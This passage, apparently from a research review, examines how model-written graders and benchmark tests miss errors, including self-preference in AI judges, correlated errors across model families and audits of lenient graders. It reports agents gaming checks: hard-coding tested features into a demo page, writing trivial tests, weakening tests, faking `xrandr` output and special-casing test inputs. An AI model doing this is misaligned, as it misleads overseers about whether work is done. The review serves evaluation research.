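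In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the suite and see the name and result of each test. Eleven did so, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. But the browser tests run on a demonstration page, and in seven runs the agent had built at least one of the tested features directly into that page, while the library's own version was missing or never used. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused library code, which left the scores unchanged. One GPT run had no library at all, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The Claude agents wrote no unit-test files when they had the suite, compared with 10 or 11 per run without it.

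In both conditions, the agents seem to have treated their work as finished once it passed whatever check was at hand. This is worrying in a model that writes graders, because a model that relies on unit tests alone for its own data table may well do the same when it grades someone else's. But the experiment covers 18 runs of one task, and none of the agents had to write a grader for another model. They might apply a higher standard if explicitly told to decide whether work is complete.

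Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes a similar habit from experience with training and evaluating such agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, passes them and declares the task done. Fu does not call this reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole and tampers with nothing. An example that Fu takes from MONA, a Google DeepMind paper, shows how little such a test can require:

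```python
assertEqual(f([]), [])
```

The assertion is correct, but the function `f` can satisfy it by returning an empty list every time.

Fu does not measure how often this happens, and says its origin is still unclear. The proposed mechanism is that the agent caters to a shallow grader it imagines. Such an agent knows its test is thin but expects nobody to look further, so it could write a strict grader when asked for one, whereas an agent with a low standard would believe the thin test is adequate and write thin graders too.

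Models differ in how far they treat passing their own tests as a reason to stop. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had one agent write tests, then code, and revise both for up to ten rounds. Whenever the code passed, a prompt suggested strengthening the tests, but the agent could stop instead. In the first round, DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely stopped, even though much of its code already passed. GPT-5-mini generally stopped only after its code passed. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model sometimes stopped in later rounds while its code was still failing its own tests.

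In this experiment, the agent's tests improved on the whole, although an agent that may edit its tests could make them pass by weakening them, as Kimi K3 did. Over successive rounds, the tests accepted the correct code more often and caught more of the small faults that Yu and colleagues planted in it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method solved 90.8% of 455 programming tasks, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary agent. Self-written tests can evidently be useful, but planted faults don't show whether the tests got any better at catching the agent's own misunderstandings.

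### What a fresh instance would change

In these experiments, a model's tests can miss an error in its code because the model copies an error already in the conversation, misreads the task both when writing the code and when writing the tests, or tests too little. Models usually write graders in a separate session, so it matters which of these causes would remain if a fresh instance of the same model wrote the tests.

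A fresh instance that saw only the task couldn't copy mistakes from the code into its tests. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, showing the model only the task reduced the share of undetected faults from about 86% to 75%. Even a grader written before anyone attempts the task can repeat mistakes from a reference solution. In pipelines such as the one behind DeepSeek-V3.2, one agent writes the solution and the check together, so a mistake in the solution can end up in the grader. The grader would then accept later attempts that make the same mistake and reject correct ones.

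A fresh copy of a model may or may not repeat an earlier misreading. In one BOBA-Bench case, an earlier request had added commands to a Python library that worked on their own, and a later request asked for a way to combine them without mentioning that they should still work on their own. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the standalone use in all eight of its attempts, each in a fresh conversation, while Opus 5.5 never did. A fresh Opus 4.8 would probably not have tested that use either. But in Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy of Claude often caught faults that the original session's tests had always missed. Kimi K3 produced its code and reference values in the same session, so its mistake with the material parameter may have come from misreading the task twice, or from misreading it once and carrying the result over.

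Thin testing would probably persist even with a fresh instance of the same model, because the new instance would apply the same standard. But thin tests favour the model's own family only if they leave out the cases that family tends to get wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's solver fits that pattern, since it failed on a distorted shape, the kind its tests left out. However, a GLM-5.2 solver for the same task also failed on the distorted shape after passing its own, more general checks, so the oversight may be common to many families.

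Hamdi and colleagues used a separate tester from a different model family. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 took turns as coder and tester, and the tester could run the program but not read its source. With Astra as coder, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. It was 79.4% for Fable alone and 68.8% for Astra alone, but in those trials neither model could run its code. The testers still approved 16 wrong programs in 170 trials. Since no model tested a separate copy of itself, the gain could have come from testing in a fresh session, using a tester from another family, or being able to run and revise the code.

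## Comparisons within and across model families

The experiment with four acceptance rates would separate a shared-author effect from general leniency and from work that is hard to fault. A search of research preprints found no study that has run this experiment on graders that execute code.

Much of the material for such a study already exists. Cuadron and Gupta collected test suites for BOBA-Bench. Running each suite on wrong code from all four models, not only from the model that wrote the suite, would fill in the missing rates, though the samples would be small.

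*Silencer* (2025) had seven models each write a benchmark and take all seven, but it compares their scores, not their verdicts on work known to be wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares a model's reviews of its own work with reviews by two Gemini models and GPT-5.4. All 30 pieces of work came from one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, so the study can't distinguish a shared blind spot from a difference in reviewing skill. Some of its data are also doubtful, because in one self-review run 92% of the fault descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

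In the closest study of executable tests, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models to write tests for code that was sometimes faulty. With a task description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were accurate, meaning that they passed on a correct solution. With faulty code, only 47.1% were. But models were less likely to be misled by code they had generated themselves than by code the researchers had selected from the models' output, which counts against a shared-author effect. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after a model's own faulty code catch fewer faults, but they did not make this comparison.

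A test that copies a wrong value from faulty code will fail on a correct solution, so low accuracy is a reasonable sign of copying. But accuracy doesn't measure how often the tests accept wrong work. The newest models in the study were also from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A shared-author effect is more plausible if related models make the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models) and Helm (71 models). When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong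 options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement. The last row of the table combines the three accuracy coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

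Family clearly matters on Hugging Face, where sharing both a developer and an architecture adds about 14 points. On Helm, the developer matters much less than accuracy. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero. In all three datasets, models from different developers still share many errors, so a grader from another family would probably share some of the graded model's errors.

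The developer's name also doesn't reliably show how closely two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Some of the agreement between accurate models might come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer count as sharing an error.

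Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own developer. More accurate models looked worse than they were, because the judge marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A grader that takes its expected values from its author's own solution can make both errors.

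A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared the count with the number expected if failures were independent. The excess averaged 2.04 standard deviations, and it was only 0.36 higher for two programs by the same model than for two by different models. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the average excess rose to 3.39 and that difference rose to 0.78.

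The gap is small next to the overall overlap, but it has practical consequences. When three programs by the same model voted on each answer, they achieved 27% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Groups that included different models achieved 44%.

Counting shared test failures can also understate how much the programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, which was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same underlying fault: they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. Eleven of the 34 came from one small Qwen model. On another problem, four of the twelve models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly. A model that overlooks the layout when solving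 the grid problem might also write a grader whose tests include no two grids that differ only in layout.

The published analysis compares individual models and doesn't group them into families. Several of the twelve models came from the same developers, but one of the most strongly correlated pairs, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, came from different developers.

The two studies seem to conflict on stronger models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers were identical, and Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. Models that program better also avoid the simple faults that weaker ones share. It is therefore unclear whether, as models improve, graders from different families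 will come to miss the same things.

### Judges that accept their own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the full comparison in another field. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images, such as X-rays, and then each model judged the wrong answers of all six, which gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. Each judgment took place in a fresh conversation that did not identify the model that had given the answer.

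Using only wrong answers avoids a common mistake. As *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a judge that scores its own output higher than other models' output may look biased when the other output is simply worse. In Jin and colleagues' data, every acceptance is a false acceptance. They modelled the odds of acceptance (the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting) roughly as follows, with further adjustments for individual questions and answers:

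log odds of acceptance = judge's leniency + how convincing the generator's errors are + dataset + own-error term

The own-error term applies only when the judge and the generator are the same model. It corresponds to the shared-author effect for a single model, because the other terms account for general leniency and general difficulty. All six judges had a clear own-error effect, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53, where 1 would mean no effect.

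Models may simply be biased toward their own answers, whether right or wrong. To check this, Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Judge | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
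|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the judges favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 points and their own correct answers by 10.5, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). So about three fifths of the excess on wrong answers could be a general preference for the judge's own output. The difference was not statistically significant for any single judge after correction for multiple tests, and two judges favoured their correct answers slightly more than their wrong ones. MedGemma had by far the largest odds ratio, but it favoured its own correct answers about as much as its wrong ones.

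This check may be too severe, though. A judge that works out the answer itself and accepts whatever matches will accept its own wrong answers, but it will also reject other models' correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Those rejections would look like a preference for its own correct answers, even though they result from shared errors rather than a bias toward itself. Kim and colleagues' judges underrated more accurate models for this reason.

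Another experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the same model to answer each question again without seeing its earlier answer. Only 8% of the new answers were correct, and 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

The size of these effects may be specific to this setting. The judges were mostly small models, and when they checked their own answers they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. In a sample of datasets, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher for medical images than for ordinary ones. The study also provides little evidence about model families. Gemma and MedGemma are both Google models, but the analysis treats them as unrelated, so any errors they share would make the own-error effect look smaller.

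### Claude models judging a Claude model

Anthropic relied largely on other Claude models to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7, its predecessor, summarised the new model's training transcripts for review and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Claude Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. If these models share a mistaken assumption, their agreement may reflect that assumption more than how well Opus 4.8 behaves.

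Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the constitution scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and treated the result as evidence that self-preference was not a large factor. But this test can only detect favouritism that depends on the label. Jin and colleagues' judges had no labels and still accepted their own errors more often.

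Consistent verdicts from related models are not very reassuring either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs meant to meet a criterion, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether those outputs met it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed. This correlation covers only ten models, but it is a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of accuracy.

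The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, so the assessment depends less on Claude judges. Because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are different releases, evidence about models judging their own answers may overstate the problem. Still, giving Claude and non-Claude judges the same set of known misbehaviour by models from several families would be much more informative than a test of labels.

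### What carries over to graders that run code

A judge reads a finished answer, so a familiar style or a confident explanation can sway it. A grader that runs code is usually written before the graded model starts work, and an assertion about a table of contacts gives the same result however the model writes its script. Grading with code should therefore remove any preference for a familiar style in the finished work.

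The remaining factor is how the model that wrote the grader understands the task. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can favour itself, through the test set it writes and through its evaluation of the answers. Both can occur in a grader, because the model that writes it chooses the inputs and decides what results to expect.

Jin and colleagues' experiment with repeated questions is probably the most relevant to expected results. A model that calculates an expected value for a grader is solving part of the task without seeing anyone else's answer, and a fresh instance may make the same mistake. But many graders, such as the sound one for the contacts task, don't need to solve the task. A grader's author who can run programs can also find mistakes that a judge of medical images can't check. The odds ratios from the medical study therefore shouldn't be treated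 as estimates for graders.

Graders could be worse than judges in one respect, because a grader misses the same kind of error in every attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, it could reward the same mistake thousands of times, whereas a judge makes a new decision about each answer and may catch an error on another reading.

A grader can also favour the family of the model that wrote it without accepting any wrong work. Suppose the models in one family habitually sort their output, and one of them writes the contacts grader that requires alphabetical order. The grader will pass the family's correct scripts and fail other families' correct scripts that keep the original order. The family would score higher on the benchmark only because of these false rejections. A study that compared only total scores could mistake this for a shared-author effect.

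### Tests aimed at the mistakes models make

A model's tests might be stricter on code from its own family than on other code if they concentrate on the mistakes that models tend to make. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. They studied LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems where a language model helps generate the test inputs and a correct solution supplies the expected outputs. These tests missed errors in human-written programs much more often than errors in model-written ones. The models' errors were also tightly clustered, unlike the more varied human errors.

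Yet the same tests passed many wrong programs written by models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems.

The two findings are compatible because 40% is the share of passing solutions that were wrong, not the share of wrong solutions that passed. Suppose a model submits 100 solutions to hard problems and 20 pass. If 40% of those 20 are wrong, the tests accepted 8 wrong solutions. If the 80 that failed were all wrong too, the tests caught 80 of 88 wrong solutions, or 91%. When a model usually fails, tests can therefore catch most of its errors even though many of its passing solutions are wrong.

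The comparison with human errors doesn't show that models' tests target model-like errors, either. The human programs came from contest websites and count as wrong because the official tests rejected them. Those tests therefore catch all of the human errors in the comparison, so they can't show whether human errors are harder to catch in general. People may also have fixed the obvious mistakes before submitting.

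Even if graders do target mistakes typical of models, they may still miss mistakes typical of their own family. A grader might test for letter case because models of every family get it wrong, but not test for a comma in a name because models in its own family never account for one. Such a grader would be strict towards models in general but lenient towards the mistakes peculiar to its family. The LiveCodeBench result would look the same with or without that leniency.

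Ma, Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek and Qwen models write complete tests, including the expected outputs. With up to 50 tests per problem, these often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong human submissions. The models' own solutions passed them easily, and on problems from the contest site AtCoder the solutions did much better on these tests than on the official ones. The model-written tests may miss the same mistakes that the solutions make, or they may just be easy.

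Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value, because tests that resemble each other tend to miss the same faults. Ma, Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent tests that *n* correlated tests are worth:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching a fault. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, any number of tests is equivalent to at most 20 independent ones. At that correlation, if each test has a 10% chance of exposing a given fault, even unlimited tests would expose it only about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). In their experiment on AtCoder problems, 100 randomly generated inputs per problem caught 83% of wrong submissions, but caught every wrong submission for only 22% of the problems.

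*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied four models on 200 AtCoder problems and found that test cases by the same model resembled each other more than test cases by different models did. Combining the models' tests distinguished more kinds of wrong program. Wrong solutions failed on much the same tests whichever model wrote them, and the overlap was greater when they came from the same model. These similarities make a shared-author effect plausible, but they don't show whether a model's tests miss its own errors more often than another model's.

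## Lenient graders in benchmarks and training sets, and their effects

Graders' bias towards their own model family matters in practice only if graders pass a good deal of wrong work and this does some harm. Several audits have measured how much wrong work current graders pass. People wrote most of these graders, so the audits also provide a baseline for judging model-written ones. Fewer experiments have trained models using graders known to be lenient.

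### How often developers' tests accept a wrong repair

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the pull requests in which developers repaired the code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 of the benchmark's tasks, all from the Python projects astropy and Django. For each task, Rajan gave a Claude model the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the official repair, and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared those that passed with the official repair, first by their text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counts as hackable if a patch passes its tests but behaves differently from the official repair on any of these inputs.

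| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the bug report states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the official repair (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The last column is the safer measure of wrong work, because a patch can behave differently from the official fix on an input nobody mentioned and still be valid. Some patches are plainly shortcuts, though. One for Django special-cases the test, handling security settings correctly only for the exact file names that appear in it.

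The comparison with the official repair was necessary. Sonnet 4 seemed to have hacked 14 tasks, but on three of them the only patches that passed were identical to the official repair or differed from it by about a word. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the official repair, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. If a repair is only a line or two long, fixing the bug may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

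### Why models score higher on hackable tasks

Rajan also collected the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run, the models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of this gap has a cause other than hacking.

A task can count as hackable only if the attacker gets some patch past its tests, which excludes any task whose tests are nearly impossible to pass. For example, if a test requires an exact error message that the bug report doesn't give, honest models and the attacker both fail. The task then goes into the "not hackable" group and lowers that group's average. The hackable group could therefore have a higher average even if no model had ever submitted a wrong patch.

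The data fit this explanation. Sonnet 5.5 got some patch past the tests on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and comparing those 32 with the rest gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of equally difficult tasks that the attacker could pass, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). Combining three runs of the attacker gave a significant difference (p = 0.014), but 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run were hackable, which leaves only four for comparison. Weak tests probably add something to models' scores, but these data can't show how much.

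### Wrong work among real passes

Attacking a grader shows what it permits, but not what models submit when they are trying to do the task. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent running on GPT-5.5 listed the task's requirements, looked for one that the patch might violate and wrote a test for it. The test had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent then checked that the task asked for the tested behaviour. By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong.

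| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing attempts | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' pull requests | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | Community contributors | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Developers' commits, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written by hand for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written by experts for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

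The two benchmarks with the highest rates use new tests written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Their tasks are also long, so a patch has more requirements to violate. In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to produce a compressed file smaller than another file. It cut its data off one byte short of the other file's length, which ruined the data, but the tests passed because they compared only the lengths.

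Rajan also audited DeepSWE and confirmed far fewer wrong passes, 12 of 1,344 (0.9%). The two studies covered different attempts, but their results seem to differ mainly because they used different standards for what counts as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task, which is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues rejected. Two Claude models, working separately, both judged 47 of these patches wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of the 47, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound. Yao and colleagues' figure may be too high, since their cheaper method disagreed with their full audit about half the time, mostly because of ambiguous instructions. No person checked the final verdicts in either study. The true rate for DeepSWE could lie almost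 anywhere between 0.9% and 43.5%, and if it is near 43.5%, the benchmark's average score should fall from 45.7% to about 25.8%.

### Terminal tasks and skipped tests

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of command-line tasks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. They could not see the graders. A judge model removed the attempts that solved the task honestly, which left 323 hackable tasks, or 16%. Zhong and colleagues checked 49 of these by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

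One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader checked this by running `xrandr`, a standard program that lists the resolutions. Some agents replaced `xrandr` with a script that printed the three expected lines, and others installed empty packages with the right names.

Zhong and colleagues describe graders of this kind as typically hand-written, but this is a general remark rather than a count. A single collection, SETA, supplied 238 of the 323 hackable tasks, so the 16% figure depends heavily on how SETA's graders were made. The Terminal-Bench family is a better guide to human-written graders. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 13 of 89 tasks (15%) were hackable.

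Sometimes the fault is in the software that reads the test results, not in the tests. This is why Yin and colleagues discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks. The benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes, along with tests that their authors had marked as expected to fail. Authors often have a test skip itself when something it needs is missing. For the contacts task, such a test might begin like this:

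```python
@pytest.mark.skipif(not os.path.exists("clean.csv"), reason="no output file")
def test_no_address_twice():
    ...
```

If `dedupe.py` writes no file, pytest skips the test, and the software records a pass. Checking only the exit code would not catch this, because pytest also exits with 0 when it skips every test. Yin and colleagues documented false passes of this kind in all 35 affected tasks. They found a similar fault in three SWE-bench tasks, which gave full credit when the report contained no test results, so even an empty patch could pass.

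### Graders that rely on a report

Some graders never inspect the result they are supposed to check. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record, and half of its 300 tasks require the agent to change the record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that the tool for making these changes does not alter the record. It only checks that the request is readable, then returns a confirmation that the change was made. The grader looks for this confirmation in the transcript and compares the request with the expected one. It does not check the record for the change in any of the 150 tasks.

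The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it. A request with the wrong contents still fails, so the scores do measure whether an agent asks for the right change. They can't show whether it would notice that a change had not gone through.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found a more harmful fault in τ²-bench's simulated phone company. A tool that adds data to a customer's phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but someone had disabled that check. The researchers changed 1,120 official solutions that use the tool so that each suspended the line just before that step and reactivated it just after. The grader gave all 1,120 full marks, but failed them all once the researchers had repaired the tool. No official solution uses the tool on a suspended line, so nobody knows how often the fault has affected a real score.

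Some graders rely on measurements reported by the program being graded. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which agents revive old software or write engineering programs from a specification. In one fluid simulation task, the grader relied on the submitted program to report its own numerical error. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by copying formulas from the specification and reporting an error of zero. Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that the scores on this task were evidence that models could write real fluid solvers.

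Liu and colleagues recorded 28 faults in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted wrong work. They used an AI coding assistant throughout the project, so models probably helped to write these graders. Model-written graders in controlled benchmarks were also more often too strict than too lenient. But developers are much more likely to notice a false rejection, because someone investigates when a strong model fails unexpectedly, whereas a false acceptance looks like any other pass. The recorded faults may therefore understate how lenient the graders were.

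Several of the false rejections came from requirements that nobody could meet. Four of the graders' tolerances were tighter than the specification's prescribed method could achieve. Another grader used a scale factor for foreign currencies that the specification never defined. Liu and colleagues noticed that fault because three models had produced the same figures, which differed from the expected ones.

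Graders can also pass an agent that does everything the task requires but changes something it shouldn't. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested two benchmarks of everyday computer work by editing correct runs. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out some of the work or entered a wrong value. But in 6 of 48 tasks they accepted a run that repeated its last step, for instance by asking a coworker for the same payment twice. WorkArena's grader, when it ran once after the form was submitted, accepted all 36 runs that had filled in a field nobody asked for. These graders lack checks like those in the sound contacts grader, which confirm that the script invented no addresses and altered no rows.

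Leniency is therefore common in human-written graders, and it takes many of the same forms as in model-written ones. None of these audits ran both kinds on the same wrong work, so they don't show which is more lenient.

### Wrong repairs in training data

A false acceptance in a benchmark distorts a score, but in training data it becomes an example to imitate. SWE-smith plants bugs in real Python projects and uses the projects' own tests to decide whether an agent has removed them. Its creators trained an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 records of agents at work, all of which had passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of the submitted patches with the correct repairs, leaving out patches identical to them:

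| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the correct repair on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong repair | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 judged the 169 differences on described cases and found most of them harmless, such as a different order or format in the output. Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing Opus's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 repairs that Opus had called wrong and called 32 others wrong. The rate of wrong repairs is therefore 6.4% if both models must call a repair wrong, and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. Claude models also wrote the inputs for the comparison, and no person labeled any of the cases, so the count will miss any errors that Claude models all overlook.

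Some of the wrong repairs look like deliberate tricks. One patch recognised the random numbers that the tests would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. Others look unfinished or careless, such as one that left a login service no longer requiring a secure connection.

Rajan found similar problems in two other collections. In R2E-Gym, which supplements developers' tests with generated ones, 5.4% of the compared patches were wrong repairs. In Open-SWE-Traces, released by Nvidia, nine of 384 (2.3%) were. Two of those nine had passed because the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so an agent could ignore the bug report and still earn the full reward. The three rates come from different projects and slightly different methods, so they can't show whether generated tests let through more or fewer wrong repairs than developers' tests.

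### Training against lenient tests

An early version of Rajan's audit called for a direct experiment that trains the same model on faulty and on repaired tasks with equal computing power. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and registered the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a collection with about three human-written tests per problem. Five runs used these original tests to decide the reward, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then scored all the trained models on 292 other problems with the more thorough generated tests.

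The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the thorough tests, but the models trained with the thorough tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result was well within that limit. The results for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, were also within the limit.

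The lenient tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the lenient tests but failed the thorough ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others were good enough, and failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit.

The way training uses rewards helps explain why this did so little damage. In the earlier example of eight attempts, a lenient grader gave the correct attempts and the shortcuts the same advantage. Training makes both more likely and failed attempts less likely, so the shortcuts remain, but the ratio of correct attempts to shortcuts stays roughly the same.

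Zhang's data fit this account. The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances didn't grow during training, even when training continued to 800 steps. The models had already produced most of the characteristic wrong answers before training. A check of the untrained model also predicted quite well which tasks would reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

Lenient tests could still do harm in some cases. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing attempt was a false acceptance, so training reinforced only wrong programs. On new problems that also had lenient tests, the models trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse. But five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two model families. The models were also very small by current standards and trained only briefly.

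In a separate test, Zhang looked for something close to a shared-author effect in models acting as judges, rather than in graders that run code. Two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs that the lenient tests had accepted. But Zhang's attempt to separate the effect of authorship from other differences between the programs was inconclusive.

### Why systematic errors can do more harm than random ones

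Other experiments have found much larger effects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors are the easiest to analyse. Let *a* be the rate of false acceptance and *b* the rate of false rejection, and suppose that both strike regardless of what the attempt looks like. A correct attempt then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference is

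*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Training compares attempts with one another, so what the model learns depends only on *J*, the share of correct work the grader accepts minus the share of wrong work it accepts. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work, *J* is 0.7, and the model gets 70% of the signal that a perfect grader would give. It should learn more slowly but in the right direction. At *J* = 0 the grader gives no signal, and below 0 it rewards wrong work more than correct work.

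Models can sometimes tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes *J* only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

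A grader's systematic error depends on some property of the attempt, and a model may learn to produce that property. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with a grader that accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the trigger was instead "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

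The damage in these experiments depended on how often the untrained model produced the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and attempts with the trigger always pass, those with the trigger earn more reward on average, so each round of training makes them more common. Random errors give no behaviour this advantage, because nothing the model does makes a false acceptance more likely.

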